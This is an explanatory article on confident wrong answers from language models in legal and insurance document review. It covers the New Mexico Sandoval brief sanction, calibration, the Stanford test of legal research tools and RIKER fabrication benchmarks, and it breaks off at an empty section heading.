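# Confident wrong answers from language models in legal and insurance document review

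## What a confident wrong answer in document review is

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read contracts, court records, insurance policies and claim files for lawyers and insurers. They sometimes give a confident wrong answer, which is an incorrect answer with no score or wording to indicate that it may be wrong. Someone relying on such an answer has no particular reason to check it against the document.

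A well-documented example came from a murder appeal in New Mexico in 2026. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, had taken on the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who had received a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons needed an account of the trial, and he told the state's Supreme Court at a hearing on 21 August that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

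The brief Aarons filed contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's own earlier decisions. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists these findings from the court's order. Some of the false testimony was about threats supposedly made by Aarons's own client, Sandoval. Aarons admitted that he had not verified the facts or the law before signing, as lawyers must.

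All five justices joined the order of 9 September. They held Aarons in direct contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board. They barred him from appearing before them until any disciplinary proceedings end. They also struck every brief in the appeal and appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval, so new briefs have to be written.

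Most of the well-known court cases about AI involve invented precedents. In the Sandoval appeal, the model also got facts about the trial wrong, including its witnesses, even though Aarons had given it a transcript. The press accounts don't give his prompts or the version of ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the whole transcript was in the model's context when it made these errors.

Aarons wanted ChatGPT to do document review, which means reading a set of documents to answer questions about them, usually for a lawsuit, a deal or a claim. The work consists of four tasks. Reviewers find a clause or a fact, such as the deductible in a homeowner's policy. They summarise material such as a trial transcript or a long claim file. They classify documents, for instance by whether they bear on a lawsuit. They also apply a text to facts, for example to decide whether an exclusion covers a burst pipe.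 In practice, these tasks depend on one another. Once the Sandoval summary included false witnesses, any legal argument that relied on their testimony was worthless, even if its reading of the law was sound.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Software first splits the user's question and the documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the documents are too long to fit in the model's input, or if the product is designed this way, a search step called retrieval selects some passages and gives the model only those. A passage that the search misses can't affect the model's answer.

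The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the likeliest, and adds it to the text. This repeats, with the model computing new probabilities each time, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the question, the document and what the model learned in training. Training starts with predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

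Suppose a policy has a deductible of $2,500 for wind damage and $5,000 for water damage, and an adjuster asks which one applies to a burst pipe. The answer begins "The deductible for this loss is $", and the next token will probably be a 2 or a 5, since both figures are in the document. If it is a 2, the answer will be wrong, but the sentence will read just as smoothly and may refer to the right page of the policy. The basic procedure has no step that compares the finished sentence with the policy. Many current products add a check by having the model work through the question at length before answering, go back to the document, or run a search. This can catch the error, but when the model itself does the checking, it does so by producing more tokens, so the check can go wrong in the same way.

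Fluent wording is no evidence that a model's answer is correct. A model has seen the phrasing of insurance letters and legal briefs many times in training, and can reproduce it whatever the facts are. But the deductible in one customer's policy appears only in that policy. A wrong answer about it can differ from the right one by a single digit and be just as well written. Wording is a more useful clue with human writers, since a muddled memo about a contract often means that its author didn't understand the contract. Readers judge language models the same way, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that the basic experience of using these products still encourages people to take polished answers for correct ones.

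### What "confidence" means

People who call a model confident may mean any of three things, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion.

Token probability, the number from the procedure above, is the probability that the model assigns internally to each piece of text it could write next. It applies to wording, so a model might divide its probability among "the insured", "the policyholder" and the customer's name when all three mean the same person. Each term would then get only part of the probability, even though the model has no uncertainty about who is meant. A model might also put nearly all of its probability on a wrong digit. Ordinary chatbots don't show users these numbers.

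Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "95%" or "fairly certain". The model generates this text token by token, as it did the answer, rather than reading it from an internal measurement. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether stated confidence matches the token probabilities or the truth.

Tone is the impression of confidence that the wording gives, through hedges such as "appears to" or their absence. Readers of a summary usually have only tone to judge confidence by. Token probability, stated confidence and tone can differ widely. In the deductible example, a model might give the 2 a token probability of 55%, write "95%" when the adjuster asks how sure it is, and state the figure in the same unhedged sentence it would have used at 99%.

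In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) examined the tone of language models' answers about supplied documents. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, 145 of them legal documents and most of the rest news articles. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, which cites its sources, and varied how many of the documents each tool received. The tools presented a senator's opinion as fact and repeated a worry quoted in a news story as their own assertion. They wrote with authority whether or not the documents supported them. Hedges such as "is seen as" helped little, because they don't say who holds the view.

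A confidence score, unlike a confident tone, can be evaluated in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a tool attaches 80% to a hundred answers about policy limits and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level, and if only sixty are right, it is overconfident. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, however high or low the scores are on average.

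A tool can be well calibrated without scoring its right answers higher than its wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a tool gets 80% of its answers right and gives every answer a score of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but a claims manager who has time to check only twenty files out of a hundred can't use the scores to choose which ones, because they are all the same. Suppose a second tool is equally accurate but scores all its wrong answers at 95% or 96% and all its right ones higher. It is badly overconfident, but the manager can find every error by starting with the lowest scores.

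A tool can also abstain by responding "I don't know" or "the document does not address this". In document review this is often the correct response, because people ask about many things that the drafters of a contract or policy never considered. But each abstention leaves a question unanswered, so a tool that always abstains is useless even though it makes no errors.

### Kinds of error

Wrong answers about documents fall into five rough groups. The examples are invented.

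| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication: the model invents content and presents it as fact | A claim summary cites an engineer's report that nobody wrote |
| Misreading: the text exists, but the answer reports it wrongly | A policy excludes gradual leaks, and the answer has it excluding all leaks |
| Omission: the answer leaves out something that matters | A list of the ways to end a lease lacks the one in the schedule at the back |
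| Wrong inference: the answer has the text right and draws a false conclusion | The answer quotes a 30-day notice clause correctly, then accepts a notice from day 34 |
| Wrong law or version: the answer rests on a text that does not govern the case | The answer applies the 2024 policy wording to a loss under the 2026 wording |

Fabrication gets the most press attention, but it is probably the easiest of the five kinds to catch. Anyone with the trial transcript could have searched it for the four witnesses and found nothing. The other kinds involve a real document, so a quick check that the document exists won't reveal the error. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris who collects court decisions on AI errors, described a similar range to Michigan Public (2025), from fake cases to fake quotations from real cases to real cases that do not support the argument.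 He finds the last of these harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) similarly matches errors to remedies. A free lookup tool will expose a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but catching a misstated case requires reading the case carefully. Omissions are arguably even harder to catch, because the answer contains nothing to look up.

Some evidence suggests that when a model has the documents, its errors are usually subtle. Many researchers use "hallucination" as the general term but define it differently; Hagar and colleagues mean a plausible but unsupported statement. They found at least one in 12 of 40 answers, with a rate of 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The models made up several quotations but mostly did not invent names or figures. More often, they described a document's purpose or audience without any basis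 in the text, or presented somebody's opinion as fact by dropping the attribution. In a claim file, dropping the attribution would turn "the claimant says the pipe burst on Tuesday" into "the pipe burst on Tuesday", which may be the very point in dispute. Forty answers on one topic, marked by one person, can't establish an error rate, and the tools date from the summer of 2025, so the kinds of error are more interesting than the percentages.

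Newer models still give confident wrong answers. Hicks describes tests that the legal AI company Harvey ran on AI-written briefs. The models cited real cases, but even the strongest sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

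### How many reach the courts

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early landmark, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin began his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether such errors were a problem. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

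The pace seems to be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and Charlotin credits most of the decline to better models and tools. That may well be right, but the recent figures are not final. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October, so about 150 more were added in the next six weeks. That is more than the 117 counted for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions probably belong to earlier quarters. A fall in the count would also be weak evidence about misreadings and omissions, which judges are less likely to notice.

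Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception, which he calls a judgment call, for some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The total is therefore not a count of punished lawyers, although people sometimes quote it as one. In October, by Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction; others recorded only a warning or an order to explain. The database is also of little use for comparing products, because most of the lawyers' entries do not identify the tool.

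Charlotin concludes that there are not that many cases, all things considered. That is a fair description of court decisions, given how many filings courts receive. But the number of cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many errors went unchallenged. Most document review also never comes before a judge. If an insurer denies a water-damage claim because a model misread the exclusion, and the customer accepts the denial, the error will not appear in any database of court decisions.

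## The Stanford test of legal research tools

The lawyer in the Sandoval appeal used a general-purpose chatbot. By early 2024 the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), were selling chatbots that sounded safer because they were connected to the companies' own databases of cases, statutes and legal guides. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said giving the model the right legal sources cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

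Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested these products that spring. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that LexisNexis's tool gave a false or wrongly supported answer to about one question in six, and Westlaw's to about one in three. Both companies have changed their products since, so these rates are out of date. The errors are still instructive because later tests of newer tools keep finding the same kinds.

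### How retrieval works and where it fails

All three commercial tools in the study rely on retrieval. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the documents in the database into passages. It often converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. Some systems match keywords instead, or do both.
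3. The software may filter or re-rank the results. It then puts the best few passages into the model's input, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from this material and cites it.

Retrieval helps because a model without it has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be very little for an obscure case. A model with retrieval can consult documents as it answers, but it may retrieve the wrong ones.

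Search finds text that resembles the question, but unrelated legal terms can resemble each other. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept.

A passage can also be on the right subject but not state the law that applies. Opinions stay in a database after later courts overrule them, and an Indiana decision about a policy exclusion may match a question about Ohio law almost word for word. Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court when it was asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule.

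The model can misread a passage even when it has the right one. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. In the passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.

Improving the search therefore removes only some of the errors. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) traces wrong answers on a general test set to the step that caused them. Splitting the text, searching it and writing the answer each caused roughly the same share of the errors, and outright fabrication was relatively rare. Targeted fixes, such as passing more passages to the model, cut the errors from 832 to 534, but the number from the writing step stayed about the same.

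When the search misses the right source, the model could still report that the source is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models do this. Each question showed an excerpt from a court opinion that cites a case, with that case's holding (the point of law it decided) blanked out. The model had to pick the holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct choice. Six language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The model that did so least often, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 88% on the ordinary version of the test, where the right holding was listed. Demir used mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, and stronger ones may abstain more often.

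### Questions and grading

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the evaluation, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depend on the place or date, for instance because federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have hit solar panels.

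The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's practical guides for lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, then a leading general model, without search. Their instructions to GPT-4 included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". They wanted concrete claims to compare with the legal tools' answers, but the instruction also discouraged GPT-4 from expressing doubt that might have warned a user.

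People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They first checked whether it was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect. For correct answers, they then checked whether the cited sources supported the main claims. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave no sources, and as accurate if it was correct and supported by its sources. A separate grader, who had not seen the first marks, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

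This standard of grounding is stricter than the usual one in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it matches the retrieved text. Magesh and colleagues also required the text to be valid law for the question, so a tool that accurately repeated an overruled case failed the standard.

### Results

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
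| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three legal research tools, so retrieval probably helped. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI was more reliable. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it often failed to give a usable answer. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth, and the two Thomson Reuters tools in nearly half.

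Westlaw's longer answers also gave it more chances to be wrong, since one false statement failed the whole answer. Lawyers are responsible for every sentence they copy into a brief, which is a reason to grade this way even though it looks harsh.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, where the model had relevant material and drew the wrong conclusion, contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. These shares are estimates, because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not exactly which passages reached the model.

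The tools did best on the false-premise questions, which were designed as traps, and worse on ordinary research questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested, and found that it had not. Because the questions were difficult, 17% or 33% should not be read as the error rate in a typical law office.

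### Real cases that do not support the claim

Most of the examples Magesh and colleagues print involve real cases. One of the clearest is a Lexis+ AI answer about when police may search a car without a warrant. According to the answer, if a driver can't produce identification, officers may make a limited search of the places where a wallet might be. The answer cited *People v. Lopez* and described the court in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as having upheld such a search.

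The tool cited *Lopez* as support for the rule in *Arturo D.*, but the court in *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* and abolished that rule. *Lopez* is a real case on the same subject and discusses *Arturo D.*, so a lawyer who clicked the link and skimmed the opinion would probably find the rule described there.

The error is easy to understand because a court that overrules a precedent normally has to describe it first, so a search for the old rule tends to find the opinion that overruled it. The model may have received a passage that stopped before the court rejected the rule, or it may have received the whole discussion and misread it, and the answer would look the same in either case.

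Looking up an invented case would expose it, but to catch the *Lopez* error a reader has to work out what the court decided and compare that with the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists what such a comparison involves, including the jurisdiction, date, stage of the proceedings and status of the source. A real citation can make matters worse because it makes the answer look already checked.

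Software that checks whether citations support a claim also has trouble with this. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that models used as checkers accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

Of 2,203 court matters in a public tracker, Demir counts 933 in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Specialist tools contribute to these errors. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer in April 2026 over a brief that cited real authorities but contained false quotations. The brief was prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product.

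### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not include Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product to test. The company told LawSites, a legal technology news site, that Practical Law was not intended for researching cases and statutes and would "understandably not perform well".

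This complaint was fair. In one of the study's most striking examples, the question was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, and Ask Practical Law AI failed to say that she had joined the majority. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's tool and got the right answer.

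Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool without getting it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers added the tool to the study. It hallucinated about twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable, though it answered many more questions. Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests showed a lower rate.

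LexisNexis objected to the study's definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had used the term more broadly and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. He said the company's promise covered linked citations, which a user can click on and read. He added that LexisNexis had upgraded the product in late April, after the tests.

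Magesh and colleagues answer that, on the narrow definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still call itself hallucination-free. Their argument is stronger, because a link makes an answer easier to check but doesn't guarantee that the source supports it. The difference in definitions also makes figures from different sources hard to compare, since a vendor that counts only invented cases will report a much lower rate than researchers who also count unsupported claims.

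### Later tests

Vals AI has run the best-known comparisons of AI tools with human lawyers. Its first report, in February 2025, mostly covered work on supplied documents, and Lexis+ AI withdrew from it before publication (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Its second, the *VLAIR* report of October 2025, covered legal research. Law firms supplied about 200 questions, which Vals put to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and practising lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from.

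The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist tools averaged 80% on the questions they answered, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release by Alexi. The specialist tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources.

This suggests progress, particularly for general chatbots. ChatGPT with web search matched the specialist tools on accuracy in 2025, whereas in the Stanford test GPT-4, which had no search, hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. But Vals awarded up to three points for accuracy and gave partial credit to answers that reached the right conclusion with some mistakes, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that four in five answers were free of errors. The Stanford graders would have failed many of the answers that received partial credit.

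The lawyers scored lower partly because their shorter answers lost points for completeness, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California, the lawyers understood that it was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them took it for a question about real estate.

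Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford follow-up co-written by Ho, is a better source for LexisNexis and Westlaw. It tested the companies' tools for comparing laws across all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

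The two tools erred in opposite directions. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws it should have. Westlaw's tool found 91% but answered yes far too often. It wrongly answered yes for 20 states when asked whether a state may deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits. As with *Lopez*, it cited provisions on related matters, such as deductions for child support, that give no such power.

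These scores are somewhat too low because the answer key, compiled by government lawyers, had gaps. Afane and colleagues rechecked it thoroughly only for STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. They found that 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives were laws the government lawyers had missed, and the corrections raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. Corrections would probably help Westlaw much less, because only five of a sample of 47 of its apparent false positives were correct. Westlaw's tool also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

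Other researchers have built their own retrieval systems to vary one part at a time. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four models and asked questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. On data protection, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported claim when it used keyword search, compared with 36% when it used embedding-based search. A buyer who knows only which model a product uses therefore knows rather little about its reliability.

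Only 1.5% of the keyword version's claims about data protection lacked support, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so a fifth of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The researchers also had lawyers write a separate set of questions, and those with false premises produced high hallucination rates, unlike in the 2024 study.

*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reports lower average hallucination rates for newer models, with 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% for GPT-5.2. But it counts retrieval and reasoning failures separately, so those rates leave out many answers that the Stanford graders would have called hallucinated. It also finds that hallucinations rise when the search is poor.

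None of these tests repeats the 202 Stanford questions, so they can't show exactly how much the tools have improved. The commercial products also change faster than researchers can test them. In July 2026 Thomson Reuters announced its own language model. Hron and Schwarz (2026), who both work for the company, describe the model in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* as competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 on legal and general benchmarks. The model's benchmark scores don't show how often a finished research product will cite a case like *Lopez* for the rule it overturned.

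## Tests with the document supplied

The tools in the Stanford test could fail when their search missed the right source. Reviewers can avoid that problem by putting the whole lease or file into the model's input. But a model that has the text can still misread it, or invent an answer when the text doesn't contain one.

In contract review, most questions have no answer in the text. CUAD, a widely used collection of real contracts marked up by trained law students, comes with 41 standard questions, such as what the renewal term is or whether one party grants the other a licence. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counts 4,182 pairs of contract and question in CUAD's test portion. In 2,938 of them (70%), the contract has no clause that answers the question.

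### How RIKER gets a certain answer key

To measure invented answers, a tester has to be sure that the answer is not in the documents. That is hard with real files, because somebody has to read everything and may overlook a line. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids the problem by starting from the facts and producing the documents afterwards. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, calls the method RIKER. It has four steps:

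1. Software fills a database with invented facts about landlords, tenants, rents, dates and employees.
2. Templates turn the facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The wording, the order of sections and the optional clauses vary, but no language model writes any of the text.
3. Software generates questions from the same database and looks up or calculates the answers.
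4. The model receives all the documents and a question, and a program compares its reply with the answer key.

About half the questions in the 2025 version concern a single document, such as what the monthly rent is in one lease. Another 40% combine several documents, for example by asking how many leases a landlord has. The remaining tenth are probes for fabrication. Some ask about a lease between people who appear nowhere in the documents. Their names look plausible because they come from the unused part of the same list, and the only right answer is "unknown". Others ask for a detail that a real document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong.

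Roig can also generate new sets of documents, so a model can't do well by having seen the test in training. When he ran four models on four separate sets, the scores of the best two varied by only 1.5 percentage points.

### Fabrication and accuracy by length

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) applied the method to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The inputs were 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens long (32K, 128K and 200K), which in the 2025 version corresponded to about 110, 370 and 640 short documents. Only 11 models could take all three lengths, so the last two columns below cover only those 11, using medians calculated from Roig's figures for each model.

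| Input length | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate of any model | Median fabrication rate, same 11 models | Median overall accuracy, same 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 35 | 1.2% | 23% | 87% |
| 128K | 26 | 3.2% | 22% | 80% |
| 200K | 11 | 10.3% | 41% | 62% |

Roig ran each model at several settings, and the table uses the best result for each measure. Even so, the median model of the 35 tested at 32K invented an answer to about 26% of the probes.

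Accuracy fell with each increase in length, but the median fabrication rate for the 11 models hardly changed between 32K and 128K tokens and then nearly doubled at 200K, although Roig describes fabrication as rising steeply with length. The lowest rates in the table exaggerate the trend because GLM 4.5, the best model at the two shorter lengths, can't take 200K tokens and wasn't tested at that length. Lewis (2026), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, ran the test on 91 models and also found that fabrication was less sensitive to length than accuracy.

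Some models get much worse with longer inputs than the averages show. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers on 7% of probes at 32K tokens, 14% at 128K and 70% at 200K, a length its developers say it can handle. Qwen3 Next 80B's rate rose only from 7% to 10%. A buyer can't tell from a model's advertised maximum input length how much its fabrication rate will rise, so it makes sense to test at the length the work requires.

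Longer inputs reduced accuracy most on questions that combined information from several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of single-document questions correctly at 32K tokens and 82% at 200K. On questions that required counting, adding or comparing across documents, its accuracy fell from 93% to 61%.

Individual rates deserve some caution. Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated on 41% of the 32K probes in the 2025 version but on only 7% in 2026, when Roig used many more questions. He had attributed the high 2025 rate to the small number of probes.

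### Good readers that invent answers

Roig's main finding is that a model can read documents well and still invent answers when there is nothing to find. He compared each model's accuracy on single-document questions with its fabrication rate, both at 32K:

| Model | Correct on single-document questions | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
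| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B are almost equally good at finding the rent when a lease states it. When the lease doesn't state it, Llama 3.1 70B invents an answer half the time and GLM 4.5 Air about one time in thirty. A law firm that tested both models only on questions the lease answers would miss this difference.

Size doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models in the study, fabricated on 27% of probes, far more often than several smaller models. Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, so Roig infers that a model's ability to resist fabrication comes mainly from its training. That is plausible, though he didn't compare training methods directly.

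Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and many developers use zero for factual work. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, but in 53% of them some higher setting produced less fabrication than zero. The differences were mostly small, with a median gap in overall accuracy of about two percentage points between the best and worst temperatures at the 32K length.

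Temperature had a larger effect on whether long-input answers finished. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the output limit in 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at temperature one, usually because it was repeating itself. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable but does not prevent invented ones.

### When the answer is a summary

RIKER's questions have short answers that a program can mark. Reviewers also ask for summaries and comparisons, where a model can get every name and figure right and still misrepresent the document. Hagar and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on this kind of work. They found errors in 12 of the 40 answers, mostly overstated interpretations of the documents.

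The researchers gave the tools 10, 100 or 300 documents. Gemini's input held all 300 documents (about 923,000 tokens), while ChatGPT and NotebookLM used retrieval. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave only 10 answers, compared with 15 from each of the other tools.

One question required comparing a Supreme Court decision with a newspaper article about the same case. ChatGPT and Gemini both made errors on it with every set of documents, even the smallest, which suggests that length wasn't the only cause.

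Faulty answers from Gemini contained four errors on average, and those from NotebookLM contained three. Hagar and colleagues rated 14% of the errors as alarming. In one of these, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited.

NotebookLM's lower error rate comes from only 2 faulty answers out of 15, so two more would have doubled it. The tools also differed in their models and their handling of documents, so the study can't show that NotebookLM's citations caused the lower rate. The study is better evidence of what to look for when checking a summary.

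### Closed models

Roig's 2026 tests included no closed models, so they left out most of the products that law firms and insurers buy. Lewis tested some closed models from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on scored 97.9% overall at 32K, 96.2% at 128K and 95.3% at 200K, a much smaller drop than most open-weight models showed in Roig's study. With reasoning off, it scored 88.7% at 32K.

A model can score high overall and still fabricate answers. If a tenth of the questions are probes, as in the 2025 version, a model that invented answers to half of them and got everything else right would score 95%.

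Closed models also differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 failed to answer an obscure question correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 98% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 did so only 3% to 4% of the time. The questions tested memory and involved no documents, but such a large difference between one company's models is a good reason not to apply the open-weight fabrication rates to closed models.

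*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It gave 19 models whole contracts from the CUAD dataset and told them to reply "no related clause" when they found nothing. Closed models rarely missed a clause completely. Their rate of false "no related clause" replies ranged from 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7% for GPT-4.1, compared with 31% for one small open-weight model.

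The opposite error, returning a clause for a question that had no answer, was more common. Two of the published scores weight missed clauses and false finds differently, and together they imply that GPT-4.1 made this error on roughly a fifth of such questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nearly half. Some of the returned clauses may have been relevant ones that the annotators missed, but a reviewer would still have had many irrelevant passages to read.

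On a different measure, Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives grounding scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the strongest current ones may well do better.

RIKER may also be easier than real review. Its documents are short and tidy, with no scanning errors and no contradictions between them. A 200-page credit agreement with defined terms, cross-references and three amendments may be harder to review than a set of RIKER documents with the same number of tokens. A low fabrication rate on RIKER is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish that a model will be reliable on such an agreement.

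### An explicit "not stated" option

The simplest precaution is to give the model a way to report that the answer is missing. The instructions can require either an answer or the phrase "not stated in the document", and the form that receives the output can have a separate field for that phrase. Wording questions so that they don't presuppose an answer can also help. For example, a reviewer can ask "Does the lease set an early termination fee, and if so, how much?" instead of "What is the early termination fee?", which assumes there is one.

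A model given the option to say that no answer is right may still not use it. In Demir's test of case holdings, which included "none of these" as a choice, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose a wrong holding in 81% of the questions that had no right holding, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 67%. Both wrongly chose "none" in fewer than 3% of the questions that did have a right holding. OpenAI's analysis of guessing helps explain why these small models were far too ready to answer.

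A tool that answers "not stated" too often causes a different problem, because a reviewer may conclude that a contract lacks a clause it actually contains. A firm should therefore test with questions that can be answered from the document and questions that can't, and record the error rate for each separately.

### Matching quotations against the source

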